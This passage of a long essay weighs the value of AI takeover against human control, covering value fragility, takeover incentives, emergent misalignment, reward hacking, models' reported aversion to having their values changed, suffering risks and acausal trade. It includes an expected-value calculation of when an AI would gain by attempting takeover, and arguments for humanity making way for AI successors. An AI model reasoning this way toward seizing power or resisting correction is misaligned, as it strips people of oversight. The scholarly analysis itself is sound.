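Christiano would keep humans in control even if an AI successor were likely to be good, because people could still hand over the universe later. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 0.1, and that human control is worth 0.5. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.45. If people could first find out which it was, they would hand over only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

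Barnett rejects this reasoning because the option is valuable only if the people in charge would use it well, and he sees no reason to trust future humans more than AIs. He also objects that people now alive will die of old age before anything is decided. His first objection is a fair criticism of the arithmetic. If people would refuse to hand over even after learning that the AI's future was worth 0.8, waiting would be worth 0.5 rather than 0.65. Waiting would still be worth slightly more than handing over at once, but only because of the numbers chosen.

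### The case for replacing humanity

Some philosophers go beyond saying that AI successors might be acceptable. Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we may have a duty to make way for them. He reasons that if we can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. We may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever bodies and minds we choose, and could design them to have better lives than ours. They would need the resources that our descendants would otherwise use. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that these creatures can have those resources.

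The argument is easier to accept for generations than for individuals. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer argued that killing a person is wrong partly because she wants to go on living, and creating someone new would not satisfy that wish. A child who is never conceived has no such wish. If people stopped having children and artificial beings took over when the last person died, nobody's life would have been cut short against their wishes, though many people might have missed out on having a family.

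This does little to make a takeover look better. The successors Shiller describes have traits that we choose, whereas an unaligned AI by definition has goals that nobody intended. His argument also depends on the harm to living people being comparatively small. A takeover that killed billions of people would not meet that condition, however well the AIs lived afterwards.

The economist Robin Hanson has defended AIs as our descendants without asking us to design them so carefully. Human values have changed enormously, and he expects them to keep changing even if nobody builds advanced AI. People a thousand years from now may disagree with us as deeply as we disagree with our distant ancestors. He asks why we are entitled to prevent whoever comes after us if we don't think our ancestors were entitled to prevent us.

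His critics can reply that we and our ancestors had more in common than it appears. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader imagined a caveman who learns that we no longer live in caves or sit around campfires, and pities us for having neither shelter nor company. Seeing a house would reassure him, because we still want the things he wanted and have found better ways to get them. A civilisation that cared only about paperclips would not be pursuing love or friendship in a new way. Another reader doubted that the comparison extends that far, because a human mind copied into a computer and raised in a different environment might also lose those wants. If he is right, keeping AIs out of power would not by itself preserve our values.

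Other critics reject the idea that we should choose our successors by adding up welfare. Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the universe would be better without us. He thought that humans judging this plan should first consider whose side they were on. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing Conservatism*, argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Few people would swap a friend for a stranger who was slightly better company. Someone who accepts either argument could agree that an AI civilisation would have high total welfare and still oppose creating it at humanity's expense.

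Forethought has published a more moderate case for giving power to AIs that pursue what is good. It argues that even if these AIs created something alien to us, they would only need to do better than the alternative. If people carry on as they are, the future will probably fall far short of its potential, and human values will shift dramatically anyway. The piece also suggests a compromise, in which today's values govern the region of space around us and distant places are used to create as much value as possible. Someone attached to human ways of life would lose very little, since Earth and its neighbourhood are a tiny part of what is within reach.

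On the total view, the compromise would be almost as good as complete replacement. But people could insist on it only before they lost power. AIs that had already taken over would have no need to bargain, and whether they left us the region around Earth would depend on what they wanted.

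## Judging how far an AI's goals can differ from ours before value is lost

If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claimed in 2009, a future shaped by an AI with slightly wrong goals would lose nearly all its value. Later writers have asked which errors in an AI's goals would have this effect, and whether the AIs that companies actually train are likely to have them.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The case in *Value is Fragile* rests on four premises:

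1. People value many different things, and no short description covers them all.
2. A powerful optimiser takes resources away from anything its goal leaves out.
3. Some omissions ruin everything else.
4. Nothing puts a missing value back later.

If all four are true, an AI whose goals are nearly right could still create a future worth about 0.

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky explains the first premise in terms of information. An AI that had to act well without ever consulting people again would need a goal containing a great deal of data, because an AI with a simple goal would not act acceptably in a universe like ours.

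Besides the mind that never gets bored, Yudkowsky gives two examples of ruinous omissions. One mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second mind is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be.

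Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would keep even a worthless goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has. Many people expect it to notice that the goal is worthless and choose a better one, but a paperclip maximiser would predict that changing its goal leads to fewer paperclips. He also does not expect every intelligent mind to feel boredom. Any efficient agent has to explore its options, but most would search only as long as searching was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

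He adds that valuable things appear because something that values them works to create them. This ignores value that arises as a by-product of pursuing other goals. A reader of *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern economy produces huge amounts of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it.

### Four things out of five

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to spend on five things people care about: health, friendship, knowledge, beauty and novelty. The benefit from each is the square root of what the AI spends on it, so four times the spending gives twice the benefit. Total benefit is highest when the AI spends 20 on each. If the AI's goal leaves out novelty, it will spend 25 on each of the other four and nothing on novelty, even if it has no aversion to novelty, because any spending there would leave less for the other four.

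The size of the loss depends on how the five things combine. If their benefits add up, the total is 20 instead of 22.4, a loss of about 11%. If lacking any one of them makes life worthless, as in all of Yudkowsky's examples, we should multiply the five amounts instead, and the value is zero.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the features. They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature its goal omits ends up at its minimum. The person becomes worse off without limit only under further conditions, one of which is that an omitted feature can fall low enough.

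"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety, and the wellbeing of the community, but tell the system to maximise only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose. They can do better if they keep changing the goal as neglected features get worse, but people could no longer make these corrections once an AI had taken lasting control.

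Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that trained AIs would leave out any human value completely. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. But AI systems that have learned from photographs rarely make faces without noses, and Grace expects AIs that learn values from examples to get the proportions slightly wrong rather than leave a value out.

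The table below uses the five-part example to show how much this matters. The AI gives full weight to four of the parts and a smaller weight to novelty, and it maximises the weighted sum of the benefits. The last two columns show how good the result is for people, as a share of the best possible.

| Weight on novelty | Units spent on novelty | Value if benefits add up | Value if all five are essential |
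|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 92% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 89% | 0% |

(The last column uses the fifth root of the product of the five amounts, so that doubling all of them doubles the value.) Even when novelty is essential, an AI that gives it a tenth of the weight it should still keeps half the value, and it loses everything only if it gives novelty no weight at all. These figures depend on the square roots, which give the AI diminishing returns and so a reason to spend at least a little on each thing it values. Without diminishing returns, it would put all its resources into whichever thing had the greatest weight.

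*On the fragility of values* makes a related point about an AI that has the right goal mixed with another one. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of human value and a second goal that can add at most one point. It would never sacrifice more than one point of human value for the second goal, because the gain could not make up for the loss. If a great future is worth millions of points, the mixture does almost no harm. This limit on the loss no longer holds if the second goal can add unlimited points.

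Critics of Grace's comparison say that an ordinary computer-generated face is the wrong test. They argue that an AI reshaping the world would look for whatever scores highest, and the image that a network scores as most like a face may not look like one. Defenders reply that an image generator's most typical output looks normal. The two sides disagree about whether a future AI would act more like the generator, which produces likely examples, or like a search for the highest score. Grace accepts that the comparison has a serious exception, because an AI that only pretended to have the goals its trainers wanted could actually have almost any goal.

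### What the argument needs

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, distinguishes value fragility from the claim that minds which start out slightly different will still disagree after they have thought everything through. Value fragility is the claim that if two settled sets of values differ slightly and someone optimises the future very hard for one of them, the result will be poor by the standards of the other. Carlsmith's best guess is that the claim about lasting disagreement is false, and that small variations on one person would often end up with the same values. If an AI starts close enough to us that its values would end up the same as ours, value fragility gives no reason to expect a poor result by our standards.

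The argument also depends on extreme optimisation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In the extreme version relevant here, two goals can match on all the ordinary options but differ completely on the best option in a vast range. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes in an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, illustrates this with moral theories. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is right. But taking one theory to its extreme might mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking the other to its extreme might mean filling it with people singing hymns inside giant jewelled cubes.

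An advanced AI might not push its goals to extremes. It could get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need the galaxies only for the last 1%. It could also follow rules about how to act while pursuing its goals. Carlsmith also thinks the paperclip example makes fragility look more plausible than it is, because paperclips are nothing like what people value. It is less clear that an AI would cause disaster if it tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of each.

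#### Why an AI would take over at all

Fragility is most relevant to what happens after a takeover. An AI can have reason to take over even if fragility is false. If it could take over easily and safely, a small gain would be reason enough, even if a world run by people already gave it 99% of what it wanted. A very virtuous AI might take over for the same reason, unless its values forbade it.

Fragility matters more when a takeover might fail, because the AI then has to weigh attempting one against living under human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. If it values a human-run future at 0.99, it gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 99%. If a human-run future is as bad for it as a future full of paperclips would be for us, and it values that future at 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough.

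People could make a takeover less attractive by credibly promising AIs a share of the future. An AI could also avoid the worst outcomes for us by giving some weight to what people want. Carlsmith points out that this weight has to be large enough to affect what the AI does. Someone may sincerely wish ants well but never help them, because other concerns always come first. The AI would also have to understand what people want and be able to provide it.

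Sharing power among many AIs is a less certain remedy. Carlsmith has not found a strong argument for the common feeling that fragility is less of a worry if no single AI is in charge. If one AI wants paperclips, another wants staples and a third wants drawing pins, dividing the universe among them produces three worthless regions instead of one. The division helps if people keep a region for themselves, or if some of the AIs want others to be free to live as they choose. Today, billions of people who don't share a selfish person's goals mostly leave her property alone, but the laws that protect her come from a society that needs people, and a society run by AIs might not.

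### Whether the argument also condemns people

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith asks what stops the argument from applying to other humans. Some of his friends would be content with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality, or with repeating the best experience forever. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of worthless futures, so if those friends kept their views after reflection, they would be as dangerous by his standards as a paperclip maximiser. Utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each group might see the others' ideal future as a waste. Taken far enough, the argument would imply that we should distrust our own future selves, whose values may change after reading a book or falling in love.

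Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and that nobody should have unchecked power over everything anyway. Before AI, people who disagreed lived together partly because none of them could impose their values on all the rest.

The usual reply is that people are more alike than they seem. They share a kind of brain, the same basic emotions and much of their upbringing, so they may come to agree after enough thought. Future generations will inherit most of this even if their customs change, so we have some reason to expect their values to be closer to ours than an AI's would be. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended properly. It is also unclear how similar values need to be, since the argument from extremes sets no limit on how small a difference can cause value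 to be lost.

Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion. If people would still disagree after any amount of reflection, human values cover a range. Letting an AI with goals inside that range decide the future would be no worse for you, on average, than letting a stranger decide it.

The benefit of preventing takeover is F − U, the gap between the value of a human future and that of an AI future. This gap is small when value is either very fragile or very robust, and much larger in between. Suppose, for illustration, that other people's values are one unit away from yours and an unaligned AI's are five units away. If value halves with every tenth of a unit, you get about 0.1% of the possible value from other people and practically nothing from the AI, so it hardly matters to you which of them wins. If value halves every two units, you get 71% from people and 18% from the AI. If it halves every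 50 units, you get 99% and 93%.

The extreme fragility of value is therefore a poor reason to prefer human control, unless your own values are sure of a share of the human future. The case for human control is strongest if value can survive ordinary disagreement among humans but not the larger differences between humans and AIs.

### The goals of current AI systems

How far an AI's goals would be from ours depends partly on how companies train it. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note he describes as rough, Davidson (2025) expects AIs to care about things that people can recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both people and AIs learn. Companies then reward AIs for appearing kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness.

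Internet text is running out, and Davidson expects future systems to get most of their later training from automated tasks such as games and programming. These tasks reward whatever makes the AI productive. An AI might learn to want steady progress, well-organised code and nothing unnecessary, and to dislike seeing a clock that shows it is behind schedule. If AIs with such drives took over, they might use large parts of the future for things people don't value. Davidson still expects them to create a lot that people would value, because companies would also give them some training in being kind. He suggests training programming AIs in simulated companies, where they would sometimes be judged on how they treated colleagues and customers.

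#### Preferences measured by forced choice

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured whichever came first. For each model, they then gave every event a score with some random variation and checked how well the scores predicted the model's choices.

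Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest had circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options. When the researchers asked them open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they gave the answer they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. Different large models also gave similar scores, probably because companies train them on much of the same text.

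Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from a fitted curve on which going from 10 lives to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Few people would accept weighing lives this way as a moral principle, so the figures may partly reflect how a model processes numbers in a short question.

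Larger models tended to choose against outcomes in which an AI gained power by force or their own values were changed, especially values tied to strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues do not conclude that current models actively resist such changes. The results weaken the idea that models have nothing like values, but they consist only of consistent answers to questions, and the models did not have to give anything up for those answers.

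#### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that one training error can bring many others with it. Grace's slightly wrong proportions, which would be a good picture of an AI's goals if training errors were small and independent, may therefore understate the difference from ours. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) language models on computer code with security flaws, and that the models then behaved in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of the Chinese model Qwen. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the flawed code as educational. What the models learned therefore seems to depend on the apparent purpose of the code as well as its content.

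Fine-tuning on other narrow material has the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty before the fine-tuning. The honesty score rose to at least 74.6%, above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The model evidently still had a usable concept of honesty while it behaved worse, so learning human concepts is not enough to make an AI act on them.

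*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists several later findings on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave more broadly. Researchers have produced it through reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure success. MacDiarmid and colleagues found this in the kind of training that companies use for real products. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction, and later argued that training finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. If so, an AI's goals may be wrong in many respects at once, and differ from ours more than a list of small errors would suggest. Good conduct might equally spread from narrow training, though these experiments did not test that.

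Safety tests can miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models further on harmless data, and also mixed harmless data into the original training. The models then did well on general tests but still misbehaved when a question resembled the original training material.

Suppose a company finds in testing that a new model does not reliably stay within the limits it was given. That result would be evidence about whether such a model might one day seize control, but not direct evidence about what it would do with the galaxies afterwards.

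The evidence is weakest on that question. None of these models had a real chance to take over the world, so none had to choose between restraint and getting everything it wanted. Most test questions also concern everyday situations, where people with very different goals can give the same answer, as Alexander's utilitarians and believers do. A far more capable AI might notice conflicts among its drives and resolve them in ways nobody could predict from its earlier answers. Soares expects the first such minds to be made of badly connected parts, and their final goals to depend on the details of how they sort those parts out.

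### Why an AI that took control is not a typical AI

Only the AIs that take control matter for U, so even a perfect survey of AI goals in general would not describe the right group. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the AIs companies might build have good goals, meaning that they would use the future in ways people would value. Suppose also that 2% of the AIs with good goals would take over, compared with 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 possible AIs, 16 of the 800 with good goals would take over, as would 40 of the 200 with bad goals. Only 16 of the 56 AIs that take control, or about 29%, would have good goals.

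The result depends on how many times more likely a bad AI is to take over than a good one. In this example, it is ten times as likely. If a bad AI were only twice as likely to take over, good AIs would make up 67% of those that took control. If it were four times as likely, they would make up half. Multiplying both takeover rates by the same number would leave these shares unchanged.

Davidson gives a reason to think the ratio may be modest. Almost any agent with long-term goals, even excellent ones, can achieve more of them by gaining control. Whether it tries depends mainly on how strongly it objects to breaking laws, overriding people and resisting correction. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training failed to give the AI those objections, but weaker evidence that its final goals are bad. Engineers might find it harder to make an AI accept correction than to make it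 care about human welfare. This reasoning is part of Davidson's argument that a takeover by AI might be less bad than one by a person.

He acknowledges that the selection effect could still be severe. We know much less about the range of possible AI values than about the range of human values, so even if AIs are kinder than humans on average, the ones bad enough to seize power could be worse than humans who would do the same.

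The experiments on emergent misalignment are also evidence against treating the two kinds of failure as separate. Training on insecure code can make a model toxic on unrelated subjects, so training that removes an AI's respect for human control might damage its other values too. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had preferences against both seizing power by force and having their values changed, so an AI can be averse to taking power but inclined to resist changes to its values. None of the models in these studies was able to take over.

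The ratio also depends on how difficult a takeover is. If takeover is very hard, only an AI that expects little from a human future has much reason to risk it, and such an AI probably has goals far from ours. If takeover is easy, an AI with good goals might also attempt it to prevent what it sees as human mistakes. Good AIs would then make up a larger share of the AIs in control, though takeovers would also be more common.

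Suppose that a future run by an AI with good goals is worth 0.5 and one run by an AI with bad goals is worth 0.02. At the original 80%, U is about 0.40. At 29%, which allows for the tenfold difference in takeover rates, U is about 0.16. If the difference were only twofold, U would be about 0.34.

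## Allowing for outcomes worse than an empty universe

In that example, even an AI with bad goals left a future worth slightly more than nothing. Some futures would be worth less than nothing, because a universe full of miserable minds is worse than one with nobody in it. If unaligned AIs are likely enough to create such a universe, U is negative.

Many people already think this way about single lives. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue that a whole civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. They use "suffering risk", or "s-risk", for the danger of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far.

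An s-risk can come true in a future that still has a positive score. Suppose 1% of minds live in agony, the other 99% are happy, and a life in agony is ten times as bad as a happy life is good. If a happy life counts as 1, the average value of a life is 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89. If agony is instead a hundred times as bad, the average is −0.01, and the future falls into class D.

Two arguments for expecting most futures to be better than an empty universe assume that somebody in power cares about welfare, which may not be true of an unaligned AI. The first is that hardly anyone wants the world to go badly for its own sake, so people with great power will more often aim at good things than at bad ones. The second comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite. He considers civilisations that use some of their energy to produce as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible,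 in which case even a weak preference for pleasure could make the total positive.

### Suffering as a tool

Pain helps animals avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor reason that since evolution arrived at pain, it may be the simplest way to do this. An AI that needed vast numbers of worker robots or programs might therefore build them to feel pain.

The workers might get no pleasure to make up for any suffering. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson has proposed that fear and disgust prompt specific responses to specific dangers, while joy leads us to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships that are useful later. If so, an AI that met all its workers' needs and did not want them to become independent would have little reason to make them capable of joy.

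Simulations are another possible source of suffering. To study psychology, an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in whatever situations it wanted to study, and then delete them. It might also rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent rivals arise, which would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and eating one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

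None of this can happen unless computers can suffer. A mind that suffers would also have to do the job better or with fewer resources than one that doesn't, which is more doubtful. As Shah pointed out to Barnett, engineers can train a network without giving it any signal that resembles pain. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which they always feel good but feel better when things go well. A superintelligence could choose from many designs that evolution never tried, but it would not look for a painless one for the workers' sake. If very simple programs can suffer, it might create huge numbers of suffering minds by accident.

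An aligned AI might do the same if the people it served did not mind. In 2012, people slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food, and many of them had lived on factory farms that mistreated them to maximise production. Customers want cheap meat, though few want the animals to suffer. An AI that cared only about humans, because its makers did, could be as indifferent to programs that suffer as any unaligned AI.

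Sotala and Gloor also discuss Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy". People who tolerate factory farming out of laziness could abandon it for the same reason if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than meat from farms. The argument also applies to unaligned AIs, which would drop a painful method when a painless one was more efficient. But some people also object to cruelty and will pay more to avoid it, so there would probably be less suffering of this kind under human control, though not necessarily none.

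Even an AI that counts all suffering might accept a lot of it to save time. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, a year spent designing painless robots would lose about 3 × 10²¹ lives. An AI that took the estimate literally and maximised total happiness might send out robots that suffer rather than wait.

### Threats between rivals

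If one power cares about suffering, another can threaten to create it. An unaligned AI might demand galaxies from a neighbour with kinder values and threaten to create tortured minds if it refused. The neighbour could be another AI from Earth or an alien civilisation. The torture happens only if the neighbour refuses and the AI carries out the threat.

*The Commitment Races problem* explains why highly intelligent agents might not avoid that outcome, even though it wastes resources and leaves both worse off. An agent that cares only about consequences will usually give in to a credible threat, and will threaten anyone it expects to give in. Each side therefore wants to commit first, one to carrying out its threats and the other to ignoring them. If both commit before learning what the other has done, neither can back down.

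An agent can make excessive demands unprofitable by refusing some of them at random. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 galaxies, both consider an equal split fair, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. One commits to taking 80. If the other accepts such demands 60% of the time, the first can expect 48 galaxies, fewer than if it had asked for 50. If it foresees this, it will ask for 50. But the policy only works if the second AI really would refuse the other 40% of the time, so a miscalculation could still end in disaster. The two might also disagree about what is fair.

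More flexible strategies have a similar weakness. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Alice and Bob each write a program to bargain for them. If Bob's program lowers its demand whenever the two demands conflict, Alice has a reason to write hers to demand more from such programs. Bob may then decide to risk using a program that never backs down.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The author now claims only that the method might stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating.

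Aligned AIs are in one way more vulnerable to threats than unaligned ones. Threatening to torture people would not coerce a paperclip maximiser, because it doesn't care about them. Sotala and Gloor see the same problem with a proposed safety measure, which would give an AI a simple backup goal in case its main goal proved faulty. If the backup goal were to reduce suffering, rivals could create suffering to coerce the AI. A universe shared between powers that care about suffering and powers that don't could therefore be more dangerous in this respect than one with only indifferent powers.

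### Goals that are almost right

An AI with goals very different from ours might never create minds that can suffer. But an AI that had learned most of what people value would probably fill the universe with minds, and its mistakes would affect how those minds lived. Sotala and Gloor conclude that a small error in a plan for utopia could cause much more suffering than a completely alien goal. Bostrom calls such a distorted utopia a "flawed realisation".

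Some of the errors could come from people's past attitudes. In Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it would give women improper sexual dreams, and considered this worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such attitudes, or to the common wish to see criminals suffer, might enforce them forever.

A simple technical error could lead to even worse outcomes. If an AI has a complete description of what people value and tries to maximise that value, reversing a sign by mistake would make it seek what people most want to avoid. In 2017 Yudkowsky proposed never giving an AI such a description, so that a small error could not direct it towards outcomes worse than death.

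This route leads to a future in class D only if an AI comes close to human values, gets something wrong that affects welfare, and then escapes correction. An aligned AI would not make that error by itself, but its makers could ask for something terrible, such as giving each person a galaxy with no rules against cruelty.

Alignment research could therefore raise the chance of a near miss as well as the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 0.5, a near miss −0.5, and complete failure 0. If some research makes success ten percentage points more likely and a near miss two points more likely, the expected value still rises by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With these values, the research would lower the expected value only if it added more to the chance of a near miss than to the chance of success.

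### The dispute over the sign of U

In the 2024 discussion on *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, two participants disagreed about whether control by AI would be better or worse than nothing. One of them, the researcher who had put its value at about a ninth, thought it was somewhat worse than having no civilisation from Earth, because aliens might make good use of the space, but considerably better than leaving distant galaxies unused forever.

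The other participant's best guess was that the expected value of AI control is negative, partly because he gives some weight to suffering-focused ethics, though he was very uncertain. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had pointed out in 2018 that the value could well be negative.

The first participant replied that he saw no strong reason to expect extreme harm. He expected an AI's own goals to produce roughly no value, with some chance of something good. The worst use of a given amount of computing power might be about five times as bad as the best use is good, but he thought incidental suffering would be far milder than that.

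On the value scale, his factor of five gives a score of −5 to a universe devoted entirely to the worst possible suffering, so a score of −0.5 would require a tenth of all resources to go to such suffering. If an AI instead uses 1% of its resources for workers who suffer a hundredth as intensely, the harm is 0.01 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.0005, which is negligible beside even a small amount of good. Incidental suffering would have to be far greater to reach −0.5, as it would be if all resources ran minds that suffered a tenth as badly as possible. Someone who expects only mild suffering as a by-product can therefore agree that AIs will be indifferent to suffering and still reject the claim that U is negative.

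#### Trade between civilisations that never meet

The two also disagreed about "acausal trade", an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might control our part of the universe, while beings who want happy minds control a region too distant for any signal to pass between them. Each side can work out that the other probably exists, and roughly what it wants. If they reason in similar ways, each may treat its own choice as settling what the other does. The AI might then create some happy minds here because it expects the distant beings to make some paperclips there. Both gain if each can provide what the other wants while giving up little of what it wants itself.

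The first participant guessed that half the value of AI control might come from such trade. The second worried about threats made in the same way. He thought unaligned AIs might compete with kinder civilisations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere. He also thought our universe may be such a small part of everything that exists that this distant influence would outweigh whatever the unaligned AIs did here.

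The first replied that smallness reduces both sides of the comparison, since distant civilisations would also care less about a small place. He still thought it reasonably likely that most of the value or harm comes from acausal trade, because civilisations may care about very different parts of reality. He was more optimistic about the result, since carrying out threats wastes resources. He guessed that extortion affects less than 5% of usable resources and that trade adds about 10% of our universe's value, but called himself "wildly uncertain" about both.

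There are good reasons to give all this little weight. Nobody knows whether the other civilisations exist, neither side could check that the other had kept the bargain, and many decision theorists deny that a choice should depend on what it cannot cause. Even people who take acausal trade seriously disagree about how much it matters. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt ranked their sources of uncertainty about how good the future will be. Shlegeris put acausal problems third, above the question of which humans hold power. Greenblatt put them in a group of lesser concerns and thought they would probably turn out fine.

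Greenblatt also guessed that about 0.5% of all resources ever used, in this universe and others, go to deliberately optimised suffering. If the same share applied to our region and such suffering were five times as bad as the best use is good, it would subtract 0.025 from the future's value. That would halve the value of an unaligned future otherwise worth 0.05. But his guess also covered futures in which AI doesn't take over. If the share were the same under human control, F and U would fall by the same amount, and preventing a takeover would be worth as much as before.

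### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an unaligned future falls into class D. If the other unaligned futures are worth g on average and those in class D are worth −b, then

U = (1 − p) × g − p × b

and U is zero when p = g ÷ (g + b). With illustrative values of 0.05 for g and 0.5 for b, the break-even probability is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. At a 5% chance of class D, U is about 0.02, and at 15% it is about −0.03.

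The table gives the break-even probability for other illustrative values. A score of −5 is the extreme case in which the AI devotes everything to causing the worst possible suffering.

| Average value of other unaligned futures | Class D worth −0.05 | Class D worth −0.5 | Class D worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 29% | 4% |

If most unaligned futures are nearly worthless, a small chance of something terrible is enough to make U negative. With g at 0.01, U is negative if the chance of a future worth −0.5 is above 2%, and no evidence is precise enough to show whether it is. But if class D consisted only of the mild incidental suffering described above, worth −0.0005, its probability would have to exceed 99% to make U negative with g at 0.05.

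These break-even probabilities, like U itself, assume that an unaligned AI is already in control. Human control may carry the same risk of suffering, so U alone, even if negative, does not show how much that risk adds to the case for preventing a takeover. Suppose human futures are worth 0.5 outside class D, and class D is worth −0.5 whoever is in control. If class D cannot occur under either humans or AI, F − U is 0.45. A 10% chance of class D under AI control alone raises F − U to about 0.51, but a 10% chance under both lowers it to about 0.41, because a human future loses more value than an AI future if it falls into class D. With these values, the risk of class D strengthens the case for human control only if it is nearly twice as high under AI as under people.

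## Choosing whose welfare counts

How much worse an AI takeover is than human control depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose an unaligned AI could bring about either of two futures. In one, all humans die and conscious AIs build a flourishing civilisation worth 0.6 on the value scale. In the other, eight billion people live comfortably on Earth but have no political power, and the AI fills the galaxies with machinery that experiences nothing, so the future is worth about 0.

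The future without people is far better than the future with people on the total view, but worse on the person-affecting and species-preserving views. Someone with a suffering-focused view would want to know how much misery the AI civilisation contained. Someone who thinks mainly about rights might object to both futures, because nobody agreed to the risk.

### The total view

The total view appeals to people who think welfare matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs. A child's pain is just as bad if she lives a thousand years from now. If creating happy lives also makes the world better, most of what we could gain or lose lies in the distant future, because far more people could live then.

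*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) cautiously estimates that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second that we delay settling space. At that rate, a delay of a ten-thousandth of a second loses more potential lives than there are people alive today.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters much more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He estimates that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This assumes that settlers could use the galaxies for at least a billion years, since 1% of a billion years is ten million. On the same assumption, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

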